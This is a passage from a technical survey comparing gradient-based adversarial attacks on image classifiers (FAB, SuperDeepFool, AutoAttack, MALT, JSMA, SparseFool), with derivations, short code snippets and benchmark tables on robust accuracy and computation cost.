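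FAB's nine-point lead over PGD in l2 is misleading, because most of it comes from one MNIST network. That network was trained to resist l-infinity attacks, and its gradients are unreliable for PGD in the other norms. At an l2 budget of 2, PGD left its robust accuracy at 57.8%, while FAB reduced it to 0.2%. Without this network, FAB's lead in l2 shrinks to 3.38 points, with averages of 39.57 for FAB and 42.95 for PGD. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in both l2 and l-infinity.

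FAB's lead over the best specialised attacks was smaller too. The Linear Region Attack, which is slower and exploits the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks, averaged 36.97 in l2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while FAB with only ten starts averaged 36.41.

FAB is faster than PGD if one wants robust accuracy at several budgets. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 100 starts took 12,093 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds in total for five budgets. For one budget, PGD would take about 6,400 seconds, roughly half as long as FAB.

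### Targeted FAB

FAB computes the whole Jacobian at every iteration, so it completes fewer iterations than other attacks when the number of passes through the network is limited. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On a network with ten classes, one version of FAB used 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes, which is about two forward passes and nine backward passes per iteration, with one backward pass for each other class. FAB therefore completed about 180 iterations, while an attack that makes one pass of each kind per iteration could complete 1,000.

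The targeted version always projects onto the hyperplane between the original class $c$ and a fixed target class, so each iteration needs only one backward pass. The averaging, the backward step and the final search stay the same. The target only guides the search, so any wrong label counts as a success.

Croce and Hein first target the class with the second-highest logit, then the next classes in order on further restarts. On ImageNet, attacking nine targets for 100 iterations each takes 900 backward passes, fewer than the untargeted version needs for one iteration.

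Targeted FAB needs less computation than untargeted FAB, but it isn't necessarily weaker. In a large test of published defences, Croce and Hein found that the targeted version almost always gave lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted version was almost always better.

### Deriving SuperDeepFool's projection

SuperDeepFool relies on the property that DeepFool's total step lacks: a minimal l2 perturbation is parallel to the boundary's normal at the point where it ends. Write $r$ for a perturbation that reaches the boundary with class $k$, and

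$$w = \nabla f_k(x_0 + r) - \nabla f_c(x_0 + r)$$

for the gradient difference there, which points along the normal. A minimal perturbation is parallel to $w$, so it equals its own projection onto $w$:

$$r = \frac{r \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

For any other perturbation, the right-hand side is a shorter vector. SuperDeepFool replaces $r$ with this vector, which removes the part of DeepFool's total step that runs parallel to the boundary.

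The point-to-plane formula gives the same result. The linearised boundary at $x_0 + r$ is the plane perpendicular to $w$ through that point, and the right-hand side is the shortest vector from $x_0$ to this plane. FAB's $P(x_0)$ is the same kind of projection, but FAB gives it a weight of at most 0.1, while SuperDeepFool gives it full weight and applies it only after DeepFool has reached the boundary.

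Projection multiplies the length of $r$ by the cosine of its angle with $w$, so the new point often falls short of the true boundary. The attack then has to run DeepFool again. The full procedure is:

1. From the current point, run DeepFool until the label changes.
2. Compute $w$ there, using the class that DeepFool reached.
3. Project the total perturbation from $x_0$ onto $w$ and move to the end of the result.
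4. If the label there is still $c$, return to step 1.
5. Otherwise, search back along the line to $x_0$ for the point where the label changes.

Apart from the last step, this takes only a few lines on top of the earlier `deepfool` function:

```python
def superdeepfool(x0, max_rounds=10):
    c = logits(x0).argmax()
    x = x0
    for _ in range(max_rounds):
        y = x + deepfool(x)                        # reach the boundary
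        k = logits(y).argmax()
        J = jacrev(logits)(y)
        w = J[k] - J[c]                            # normal to the boundary
        x = x0 + ((y - x0) @ w) / (w @ w) * w      # drop the sideways part
        if logits(x).argmax() != c:
            break
    return x - x0
```

On the three-class network it returns the same answer as DeepFool, because that step was already parallel to the normal.

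The ellipse shows both how the correction works and how it can fail. From the point $(1, 0.25)$ inside it, DeepFool's first step has length 0.97 and ends outside the ellipse at $(1.69, 0.94)$. The gradient there is $(3.375, 7.5)$, which points much more in the $y$ direction. Projecting the step onto this gradient gives $(0.37, 0.83)$, of length 0.91, which still crosses the boundary. Searching back along the projected step then reduces the length to 0.586, close to the true minimum of 0.585. The same search along DeepFool's direction gives 0.626.

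From $(3, 2)$, outside the ellipse, SuperDeepFool does not converge. Its first DeepFool run ends near $(1.96, 0.20)$, its second near $(1.30, 0.76)$ and its third near $(1.97, 0.16)$. After that it alternates between two points on either side of the closest one, each about 2.1 from the start. This happens because the ellipse bends too sharply. Its radius of curvature near the closest point is about 1.2, less than the distance of 1.96 from the start to that point, so each projection overshoots by more than the previous error. The projected points also never enter the ellipse, so the loop doesn't end by itself.

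Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not for alternating between them. On real networks, they found the attack usually finished within five or six iterations. They point to earlier findings that decision boundaries are fairly flat around the data, which would explain why the problem with the ellipse seldom arises.

The SuperDeepFool paper also tests switching between the two operations more often. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone gave a median perturbation of 0.15, and running it all the way to the boundary before projecting gave 0.10. One DeepFool step followed by one projection gave 0.13, and three steps followed by one projection gave 0.11. Following each DeepFool step with three projections gave 0.14, perhaps because the projections undid some of the progress towards the boundary.

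### SuperDeepFool's results

The table shows the median l2 perturbation, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were trained normally, while the MNIST network's training made it unusually robust.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MNIST, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 5.31 (43) |
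| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 1.37 (52) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | mostly failed (90,000) |

SuperDeepFool found perturbations about a third as large as DeepFool's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using less than twice as many gradients. Most of the reduction came from the improved direction. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the perturbation and the boundary's normal rose from 0.21 to 0.80. The final line search reduced the median perturbation size only from 0.10 to 0.09.

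The differences between SuperDeepFool and the best of the other attacks are small. Its advantage is speed, which is hard to judge from the gradient counts. On MNIST, 1,000 iterations of FAB are counted as 10,000 gradients, but on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, at least 100 iterations are counted as 100 gradients. Running times are a better guide. On the CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 for FMN, 1.54 for DDN, 1.71 for ALMA and 2.33 for FAB.

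On the MNIST network, ALMA's median was 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but ALMA used about 20 times as many gradients. With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, ALMA's median was four times as large. SuperDeepFool is convenient because it has no iteration budget to choose, but it can't use extra computing time to improve its answer.

The attack's main version handles only l2 perturbations and doesn't target a particular class. A targeted version succeeded on 98.2% of CIFAR-10 images, and its designers don't know why it failed on the rest. They also tried an l-infinity version on two robust CIFAR-10 networks, where its median perturbations were 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for FMN, the next best attack.

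### Attacks that take other routes

The other attacks in the table don't step onto a linearised boundary. Carlini-Wagner minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for leaving the label unchanged. It needs tens of thousands of gradients because it has to try many weights. ALMA uses a similar penalty but adjusts the weight during a single run, using the augmented Lagrangian method. DDN follows the gradient's direction and rescales the perturbation to a chosen l2 size, which it reduces after a success and increases after a failure. FMN extends this idea to other norms.

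*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that starts on the other side of the boundary, at a different image that already has a wrong label and is often far from the original. A binary search along the line between the two images finds the boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original input. At each step it solves for the valid point on the linearised boundary that is closest to the original input and within a set radius of the current point. This is FAB's $P(x_0)$ with a limit on the step, so the attack never relies on the linear approximation far from where it computed the gradient.

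Staying near the boundary helped most where gradients near the original input were poor. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median l2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini-Wagner. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three medians were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75.

### Comparisons across many attacks

All of these comparisons come from researchers testing their own attack. AttackBench is broader. Cinà and colleagues run each attack with the same limit on passes and, for every image, record the smallest perturbation that any attack finds. They then compare the area under each attack's robust-accuracy curve with the area under the curve for these best results:

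$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy on unperturbed images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Suppose the best perturbations for four images have sizes 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and an attack finds perturbations of sizes 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.4. With $\rho = 1$, the two areas are the average sizes, 0.75 and 0.85. The score is $(1.4 - 0.85)/(1.4 - 0.75)$, or about 85%.

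On CIFAR-10 in l2, DDN and APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, shared first place at 92.9. FAB didn't make the top five, but one network accounts for most of the gap. These are the l2 scores on each of the five networks:

| Network | DDN | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 86.1 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9 | 97.4 |
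| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| Defence that obscures its gradients | 83.2 | 1.2 |

FAB averages 75.4 over all five networks. Without the last network, which obscures its gradients, FAB averages 94.0 and DDN averages 95.3. FAB and DeepFool both score about 1 on that last network. Attacks that aim at a linearised boundary are therefore nearly as good as the best on ordinary networks, but they can fail almost completely where the gradients give little information about the boundary's location.

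A low score can also be due to the software. Brendel and colleagues' attack was among the five worst in l1, l2 and l-infinity. But on four of the five networks in l2, it made about 630 forward passes and almost no backward passes. Its success rates on those four were close to the share of images the networks already misclassified, so the attack had barely started. On the remaining network it computed gradients and scored 78.5.

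In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), the newest comparison, Scionis, Melis and colleagues looked for the best combination of attacks instead of the best single one. They ran seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with up to 1,000 passes per run. A greedy algorithm then built the combinations by repeatedly adding the run that most improved the combined result per extra pass. They used 17 of the networks to choose the combinations and the other 13 to test them.

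For the l2 norm and a budget of 4,000 passes in total, the algorithm chose ALMA, a related method called PDGD and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. This combination scored 98.8 out of 100 on the test networks, and tripling the passes raised the score to 99.6. DDN, the joint winner in AttackBench, wasn't in the l2 combination at any budget. A strong attack adds little to a combination if the other attacks already find equally small perturbations for the same images.

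The new APGD uses the linearised distance only to set its first search radius. It then shrinks the radius when it succeeds and expands it when it fails. It received most of the passes in the l1 and l-infinity combinations, and FMN and PDPGD, a relative of PDGD, received the rest. For attacks that change as few pixels as possible, another method, σ-zero, did better in both comparisons.

Neither comparison includes SuperDeepFool, and Scionis and colleagues also leave out FAB. The two comparisons are not fully independent, since they share four researchers, three of whom helped develop FMN or σ-zero.

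SuperDeepFool has the best published results for a quick l2 estimate, using 25 to about 50 gradients per image, but these results come only from its designers. With about 1,000 gradients, ALMA, DDN and APGD all give l2 perturbations close to the smallest known on most networks, and APGD is the strongest single attack in l-infinity. Running different attacks and keeping the best result for each image gives smaller perturbations, but takes several thousand passes per image.

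## Choosing which class to attack

A strong targeted attack takes about 100 steps per class, and each step takes at least one forward and one backward pass. Trying all 999 wrong classes for a single ImageNet image would take about 200,000 passes, so testers try only a few. Estimating the linearised distance to a class takes one backward pass, so it is a quick way to decide which classes are worth attacking.

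### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, now the standard test of robust accuracy. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks does. The table shows what each attack runs on an image when all four fail, using Melamed and colleagues' count of the passes.

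| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | one untargeted run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD | nine targets, 100 steps each | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | nine targets, 100 steps each | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | one run of 5,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

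Targeted APGD uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correct class $c$ and a target class $t$, it is

$$-\frac{f_c - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $f_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest logit. The numerator is the logit gap, so the loss becomes positive when the target overtakes the correct class. With logits of 10, 8, 5 and 3 and the third class as the target, the loss is $-5/6$. Multiplying every logit by 200 leaves it at $-5/6$, so it avoids the saturation that can stop an attack on the cross-entropy loss.

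APGD is stronger when it targets one class at a time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted DLR version in 35 of 36 cases. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. Some of the benefit may come from extra computation, since the targeted version had nine runs per image, compared with five for the untargeted version.

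The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, they leave out 90 wrong classes, and on ImageNet they leave out 990.

The distance to a class's boundary depends on both the gap between its logit and the top logit and how fast that gap closes as the input changes, so the class with the second-highest logit may not be the nearest. At $(1, 1)$ in the three-class network, class 2 has the second-highest logit, but class 3 is nearer, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 0.632. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can succeed by trying class 3 but will fail if they try only class 2.

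### MALT

MALT, the method of Melamed and colleagues, replaces the nine highest logits with the nine smallest linearised distances. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original image and take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits as candidates.
2. For each candidate $k$, compute the gradient difference $w_k$ and the linearised distance $g_k / \|w_k\|_2$.
3. Sort the candidates by distance and keep the nearest nine.
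4. Run targeted APGD on each of the nine in turn, and stop as soon as one run succeeds.

The paper prints the score with the predicted class's logit subtracted from the candidate's, which makes every score negative and gives the nearest class the largest score. Putting the logit gap $g_k$ in the numerator reverses the subtraction, so the score is a distance and the attack chooses the class with the smallest score.

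In PyTorch, the ranking needs one seed per candidate and never stores the whole Jacobian:

```python
def malt_targets(x, candidates=100, keep=9):
    z = logits(x)
    top = z.argsort(descending=True)[:candidates + 1]
    c, rivals = top[0], top[1:]
    dist = []
    for k in rivals:
        seed = torch.zeros_like(z)
        seed[k], seed[c] = 1.0, -1.0
        w, = torch.autograd.grad(z, x, grad_outputs=seed, retain_graph=True)
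        dist.append((z[c] - z[k]) / w.norm())
    return rivals[torch.stack(dist).argsort()[:keep]]

malt_targets(x)                   # 2, 1: class 3 first, then class 2
```

Melamed and colleagues derive this ranking for the l2 norm, but they test it with l-infinity budgets, for which the denominator should be the l1 norm. The two norms can rank classes differently. For example, if two classes have the same logit gap and gradient differences of $(5, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$, the l2 norms are 5 and about 4.2, so the first class is nearer in l2 distance. The l1 norms are 5 and 6, so the second is nearer in l-infinity distance. The rankings agree if the gradient differences of all the classes are spread over the pixels to a similar degree.

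### Accuracy and speed

Ranking 100 candidates takes 100 backward passes, and attacking nine classes takes 900 forward and 900 backward passes. MALT therefore needs about 1,900 passes for an image that resists every run, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack would take 5.1 times as long as MALT on such an image if forward and backward passes take equal time, and about 4 times as long if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

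Melamed and colleagues compared the two on nine networks from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain for robust models. The l-infinity budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The surnames in the table distinguish CIFAR-100 networks that different groups trained.

| Network | Robust accuracy, MALT | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Measured speed-up |
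|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.84% | 59.90% | 5.18 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.82% | 58.88% | 5.22 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 57.94% | 57.96% | 4.86 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.54% | 56.56% | 5.02 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.48% | 56.52% | 5.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, Wang | 38.79% | 38.83% | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, Wang | 42.66% | 42.67% | 3.87 |
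| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, Cui | 39.18% | 39.18% | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, Gowal | 36.81% | 36.88% | 3.42 |

MALT's advantage over AutoAttack is speed. The networks' accuracies under the two attacks differ by at most 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. On the 5,000 ImageNet test images, MALT fooled each network on one to three more images than AutoAttack did. The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's first attacks succeed on more of the images, which then never reach its slow attacks.

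Even the small differences on CIFAR-100 may be due to chance. APGD has a random element, so Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each CIFAR-100 network and kept the best result, but they took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. They say they counted an extra success for MALT only if its target class was not among those with the nine highest logits. This shows that MALT's choice of target mattered in that run, but another run of AutoAttack might have succeeded on the same image by targeting a different class.

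Later figures for Wang's two networks support this doubt. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) ran targeted APGD with the DLR loss, without MALT's ranking, and got robust accuracies of 38.81% and 42.70%. Adding various untargeted runs gave 38.76% to 38.84% on the smaller network, a range twice as wide as MALT's lead there. Croce and colleagues list 38.77% and 42.66% on RobustBench, both at least as low as MALT's results.

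The ImageNet comparison is fairer because Melamed and colleagues ran both attacks with the same software. They had noticed that even the accuracy on unperturbed images changed with the PyTorch version. RobustBench lists Swin-L at 59.56%, 0.34 points below their own AutoAttack result. This gap is much larger than the difference between the two attacks, so results for ImageNet networks are comparable only if they come from the same software.

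### What the ranking contributes

Most of the speed-up comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Square Attack alone uses more than half of the 9,727 passes. Targeted APGD on the nine highest logits would take 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT.

Melamed and colleagues ran exactly that attack on Swin-L, and robust accuracy was 59.94%. Choosing the nine classes by linearised distance took roughly 6% more passes and lowered robust accuracy to 59.84%, which is five more misclassified images out of 5,000. AutoAttack's result lies between the two.

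The extra successes come from classes that AutoAttack doesn't target. In the paper's examples, MALT succeeded on two ImageNet images where all of AutoAttack had failed, by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. MALT's first choice was also the successful target more often than the wrong class with the highest logit. This saves time on vulnerable images, since the attack stops at the first success.

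Considering more candidates didn't help. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, robust accuracy on Swin-L stayed at 59.84%, although the number of gradient calculations per image more than doubled. Nor did changing the attack that follows the ranking:

| Attack on MALT's nine targets, Swin-L | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD with the DLR loss | 59.84% |
| APGD with the cross-entropy loss | 60.52% |
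| Targeted FAB | 60.64% |

Using FAB instead of APGD worsened the result by 0.8 points, eight times the improvement from the ranking. So for a fixed budget, the choice of attack and loss matters more than the choice between these two ways of picking targets.

### Ranking once or at every step

DeepFool and untargeted FAB use the same distance formula as MALT but rank the classes again at every step. With 1,000 classes, reranking takes 999 backward passes per step, or 99,900 over 100 steps, while MALT's ranking takes 100 in total. DeepFool implementations usually save time by considering only the ten classes with the highest logits, but then a class with the 52nd-highest logit could never become the target.

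Ranking the classes once, at the original image, is reliable only if the gradients change little on the way to the boundary. Attacking nine classes leaves some room for error, because a vulnerable class only has to be among the nine. Ranking at every step can correct an early mistake, but the attack still follows a single path and can change direction whenever another class becomes nearest.

Targeted FAB did better than untargeted FAB in Croce and Hein's test, which is some evidence for fixing the target, but the improvement was usually small. On 24 CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the median improvement was 0.41 points and the largest was 4.71. As with APGD, the targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted version five, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the target.

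An attack can also choose a new target at every step by logit alone, which needs no extra backward passes. The untargeted DLR loss does this, because its numerator always contains the highest wrong logit at the current point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity improved APGD with this loss by initialising it with the cross-entropy loss, then pushing the image away from the class ranked tenth by logit for a few steps before switching to the untargeted DLR loss.

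| Network | Untargeted DLR | With the new start | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, Wang | 39.59% (216 s) | 38.94% (215 s) | 38.81% (1,241 s) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, Wang | 43.92% (1,103 s) | 42.88% (1,107 s) | 42.70% (6,343 s) |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 32.52% (647 s) | 31.40% (648 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |

With the new start, a single untargeted run comes within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on these networks and takes a fifth of the time or slightly less. It suits someone who needs a quick estimate, such as a researcher comparing many versions of a network during development. The targeted attack is still stronger, so it is the better choice for a final figure.

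Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied how to choose a target for black-box attacks, which can't use the linearised distance because they can't compute gradients. They ran Square Attack with the cross-entropy loss on a normally trained ImageNet network, ResNet-50. The attack fooled the network on 81 of 100 images without a target, but on only 53 with a random target. Targeting the most probable wrong class on the original image raised the success rate to 96%, and waiting five steps before choosing raised it to 99%. Choosing the wrong class with the highest score therefore works well even with only one target, which helps explain why MALT has so little room to improve on it.

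Their method made no significant difference on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded, whichever class it targeted. The test used only 50 images, too few to detect gains as small as MALT's.

### Current practice

The full version of AutoAttack is still the standard on RobustBench, and the example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images. Croce and colleagues also accept results from other attacks, because they want to show the lowest robust accuracy found for each network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) used a greedy algorithm to build stronger sets of attacks, which beat the best known result on 29 of 45 RobustBench defences.

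Researchers often shorten the test to save computing time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) keeps all four attacks but uses only 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This error is larger than the one Melamed and colleagues found on Swin-L when they ran only targeted APGD for the full 100 steps.

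That shortcut is safe only if the network's gradients are informative, as they appear to be in the networks that Melamed and colleagues tested. On one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's test, targeted APGD left robust accuracy at 32.34%, even though it targeted all nine wrong classes. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Targeted FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images.

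## Changing few features, or several outputs at once

The attacks described so far change almost every input coordinate slightly, and they succeed as soon as one logit exceeds another. Some attackers can change only a few features, such as a handful of pixels or keywords. Others need to change several logits at once, for example to alter five tags on the same photograph. The linear approximation can be used in both cases, but it is less reliable because the changes are larger.

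### The saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to reach a target class by changing as few features as possible. It scores each feature using that feature's column of the Jacobian. For a target class $t$, the score for raising feature $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \Big| \sum_{k \ne t} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \Big|$$

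if the target's derivative is positive and the sum of the others is negative. Otherwise the score is zero. A feature therefore scores well if raising it pushes the target's logit up and the total of the other logits down.

Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, while a second pixel has $-0.5$ and $-6$. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with totals of 4.5 and $-5.9$ and a score of about 26.6.

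The attack is a greedy loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that the attack hasn't used yet.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network predicts the target class or the attack has changed too many pixels. Otherwise return to step 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested this attack on 30,000 MNIST digits, trying all nine wrong classes as targets for each and changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkens pixels succeeded 64.7% of the time.

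The score can be zero for the most useful feature. In the three-class network at $(1, 1)$, raising $x_2$ by 0.5 is enough to reach class 3. But the column for $x_2$ is $(1, 0, 5)$, and $x_2$ scores zero because the derivatives of classes 1 and 2 have a positive sum. $x_1$ and the pair also score zero, so the attack can't start unless it is allowed to lower features. Subtracting $2x_2$ from every logit wouldn't change any label, but it would change the column to $(-1, -2, 3)$ and the score to 9, so the score depends on something that doesn't affect classification.

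### Logits or probabilities

Starting from the softmax probabilities removes this problem. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose. The two factors in the score are then equal in size, and the attack simply picks the feature that raises the target's probability fastest. If the network is confident in class $c$, the gradient of that probability is approximately

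$$\nabla p_t \approx p_t\,(\nabla f_t - \nabla f_c),$$

which is the gradient difference from the distance formula, multiplied by a small number. In the three-class network, the probabilities correctly favour $x_2$.

When the softmax saturates, its gradients become very small, which causes trouble for the attack. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant and removes the division afterwards. With a constant of 100, the logits end up roughly 100 times larger than usual. The paper reported that the attack's success rate fell from 95% to under 0.5% on one network, and that the gradients shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$.

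Defensive distillation had not moved the decision boundaries further away. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 again before computing the probabilities, and changed one pixel at a time. Their attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It did slightly worse on an undefended network, where it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average.

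Carlini and Wagner also blame the large logits for the failure of the version that starts from logits. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 without changing their ranking, so the defended network must differ in some other way too.

On undefended networks, neither starting point is always better. Later in 2016, the same two researchers compared both versions with their own few-pixel attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The table gives the average number of changes needed to reach a random target class.

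| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA from logits | 56 | 58 |
| JSMA from probabilities | 45 | 110 |
| Carlini-Wagner, few-pixel version | 16 | 13 |

The Carlini-Wagner version works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It finds a small l2 perturbation, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. It was two to ten times slower than an optimised JSMA.

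JSMA is also impractical for large images because it searches over pairs of input values. An ImageNet input of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels has about 36 billion pairs. Scoring values one at a time would be fast, but Carlini and Wagner found that the attack then succeeded much less often.

In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) kept the logits but multiplied each rival class's derivative by that class's probability, so that classes with no chance of being predicted don't affect the score. They report that this attack is faster than JSMA and changes fewer features. It would still reject $x_2$ in the three-class network, because the weighted sum $0.665 \cdot 1 + 0.245 \cdot 0$ is positive.

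Papernot and colleagues also used the scores to predict how hard a target class is to reach. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of features, or pairs of features, whose score is zero. Averaged over pairs of classes, it roughly matched how many pixels the attack needed. But it doesn't depend on the logit gap, so an input beside the boundary and one far from it get the same adversarial distance if their Jacobians are the same.

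### SparseFool

Minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, so *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) uses the distance formula to minimise the l1 norm instead. The smallest l1 step to a flat boundary changes only one coordinate.

A single pixel can rarely change enough to cross the boundary. In the three-coordinate example used for FAB, with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient difference of $(4, 2, 1)$, the l1 step raises the first coordinate by 0.5, but clipping that increase to its limit of 0.1 leaves a gap of 1.6. Modas and colleagues saw this problem on ImageNet with an l1 version of DeepFool. The attack fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but only 13% of the images still fooled the network after clipping to valid pixel values.

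SparseFool takes the limits into account while it builds the step:

1. Run the ordinary l2 version of DeepFool to find a point just past the boundary.
2. Compute the boundary's normal there, as SuperDeepFool does, and treat the boundary as a plane through the point.
3. Go back to the current image and take the smallest l1 step to the plane within the pixel limits, moving one coordinate at a time, steepest first.
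4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new image.

In the example with three coordinates, the first two reach their limits of 0.1 and 0.5, which closes 1.4 of the gap. The third rises by 0.6 to close the rest. In the three-class network, SparseFool raises $x_2$ by 0.51 and leaves $x_1$ unchanged, which changes the label to class 3 in one round.

On real networks, one round often isn't enough because the boundary curves away. Modas and colleagues found that it helps to aim for a plane somewhat beyond the boundary. Aiming further takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels. The table compares this method with JSMA and the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search, by the median share of pixels changed and the time per image.

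| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.73 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to JSMA, which had to reach a randomly chosen class while SparseFool targeted the nearest one. The one-pixel result on CIFAR-10 shows that SparseFool can change far more pixels than necessary, in this case about six times as many.

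On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool succeeded on every image by changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels, in 5 to 10 seconds. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255 succeeded on 10% to 18% of the images. On a ResNet-101, SparseFool needed hardly more pixels when each value could move by only about 25 out of 255 than when it could move across the full range.

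### Several logits at once

A goal that involves several logits gives several linear equations. Put the gradient differences into a matrix $M$, one per row, and the changes they have to produce into a vector $g$. The linearised goal is $M\delta = g$. If the rows are independent, the smallest l2 step that achieves it is

$$\delta = M^\top (M M^\top)^{-1} g.$$

Multiplying the step by $M$ gives $g$, so the step solves the equations. It is a weighted sum of the rows of $M$. Any other solution differs from it by a nonzero vector $n$ with $Mn = 0$. This $n$ is perpendicular to every row, and therefore to the step, so adding it makes the step longer. With a single row, the formula reduces to the step to one boundary.

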